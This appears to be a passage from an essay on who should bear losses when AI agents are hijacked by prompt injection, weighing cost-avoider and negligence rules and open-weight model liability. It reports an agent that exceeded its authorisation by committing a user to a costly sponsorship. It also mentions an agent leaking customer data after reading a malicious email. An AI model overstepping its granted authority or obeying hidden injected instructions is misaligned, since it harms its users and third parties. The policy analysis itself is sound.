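Both objections concern a company that expects somebody else to pay. The security researcher Ross Anderson described an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. They spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed partly to carelessness among staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

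In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a general rule that the loss should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, whom economists call the cheapest cost avoider. That party will prevent the accident if prevention costs less than the expected loss. The rule does not require anyone to be morally at fault. It works well when one party's precautions are enough, as when a hosting company delays deletions by 48 hours so that mistaken ones can be reversed.

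Both parties can usually reduce the risk from prompt injection. In a hypothetical example, the online shop has a 10% chance each year of suffering the $2 million leak. The developer could reduce that chance to 1% with extra training that costs $5,000 per customer. The shop could spend $3,000 a year on a limit that stops the agent from retrieving more than 2,000 records, which would reduce the loss from a leak to $100,000.

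| Who takes care | Expected loss per year | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Shop only | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Both | $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the shop and the developer act, though if only one of them could, it should be the shop. Putting the whole loss on either removes the other's financial reason to take care. Splitting the loss equally does not solve this. Once the shop has its limit, the training would reduce the expected loss by $9,000, but the developer would save only half of that, $4,500, and so would not pay $5,000 for the training.

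A negligence rule can do better. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Skipping the training would be careless by this test, because the training costs $5,000 and prevents $9,000 in expected harm. Suppose the developer must pay the whole loss if it skips the training, and the shop bears the loss otherwise. The developer will train the model, because skipping the training would expose it to $10,000 a year in expected liability. The shop will install the limit, because it will bear whatever loss remains.

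This solution requires a court to know what training is reasonable, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A low liability cap can also make it fail. In this example, a cap below $50,000 would make skipping the training cheaper than doing it. The shop's $60,000 cap is just high enough, but a smaller customer's would not be. Even with a low cap, developers would have other reasons to take care, such as competition over published security results.

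In theory, the two companies could also agree on the best arrangement whatever the law said, because the shop would pay $5,000 for training that saved it $9,000. In practice, one shop cannot buy a safer version of a model that everyone shares, and it cannot check whether the developer did the work. The people whose data might leak have no part in the negotiation.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a similar problem in an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts. If users could let any agent into their accounts, the agent's supplier would invest too little in safety, because websites and other people would bear some of the harm. If websites could refuse every agent, suppliers and users would invest too little in useful agents. The paper proposes guaranteed access for agents that meet standards outsiders can verify, such as keeping records and letting the user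 withdraw permission. A liability law could borrow this idea by limiting damages for companies that pass an independent test. That would give courts a clearer standard, but attacks change quickly, so a company could pass the test and still be vulnerable to newer attacks.

### Innovation and open-weight models

The main objection to heavier liability for developers is that developers cannot predict how much they would owe. A participant in the Delphi study, writing about discrimination by AI, compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if manufacturers had to answer for knife crime, they would eventually make only blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs. Developers might respond to heavy liability by withholding useful abilities or refusing small customers, and a start-up would find the risk harder to bear than Google.

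The comparison has a weakness, since an agent, unlike a knife, can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the material it processes. But the concern about unpredictability is serious. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that without a method for dividing fault, either victims will go uncompensated or developers will face liability that discourages innovation. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised.

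Yao proposes that developers build agents that check the limits of what a user has authorised and keep records. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access but not to make a large financial commitment, so a log would show where it went too far. In the online shop's case, a log would show that the agent went wrong after reading the malicious email, but not how much of the blame belonged to the model's training and how much to the shop's permissions.

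Open-weight models raise a harder objection to developer liability. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from most of the businesses that use it, and it cannot monitor or update their copies. Anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. If the developer had to pay for every resulting leak, it would probably stop publishing its models. Businesses would then depend more on the few companies that rent out access to models, and defenders would lose a useful alternative. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate the July break-in after commercial tools refused to help.

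A complete exemption would also cause problems, because a developer could publish a model's weights, sell access to the same model on its own servers and claim the exemption for both. The better rule is to attach liability to the paid service, so that a company renting out an open model has the same duties as any other supplier. A developer that only publishes the weights could still be liable for false statements about the model's security. The Coalition for Secure AI already assigns full accountability for security and safety to businesses that run open models on rented machines. If the online shop ran an open model this way, it would save some or all of its $60,000 in annual fees, but it would have to provide all the safeguards itself and would have no supplier to share the cost of a leak.
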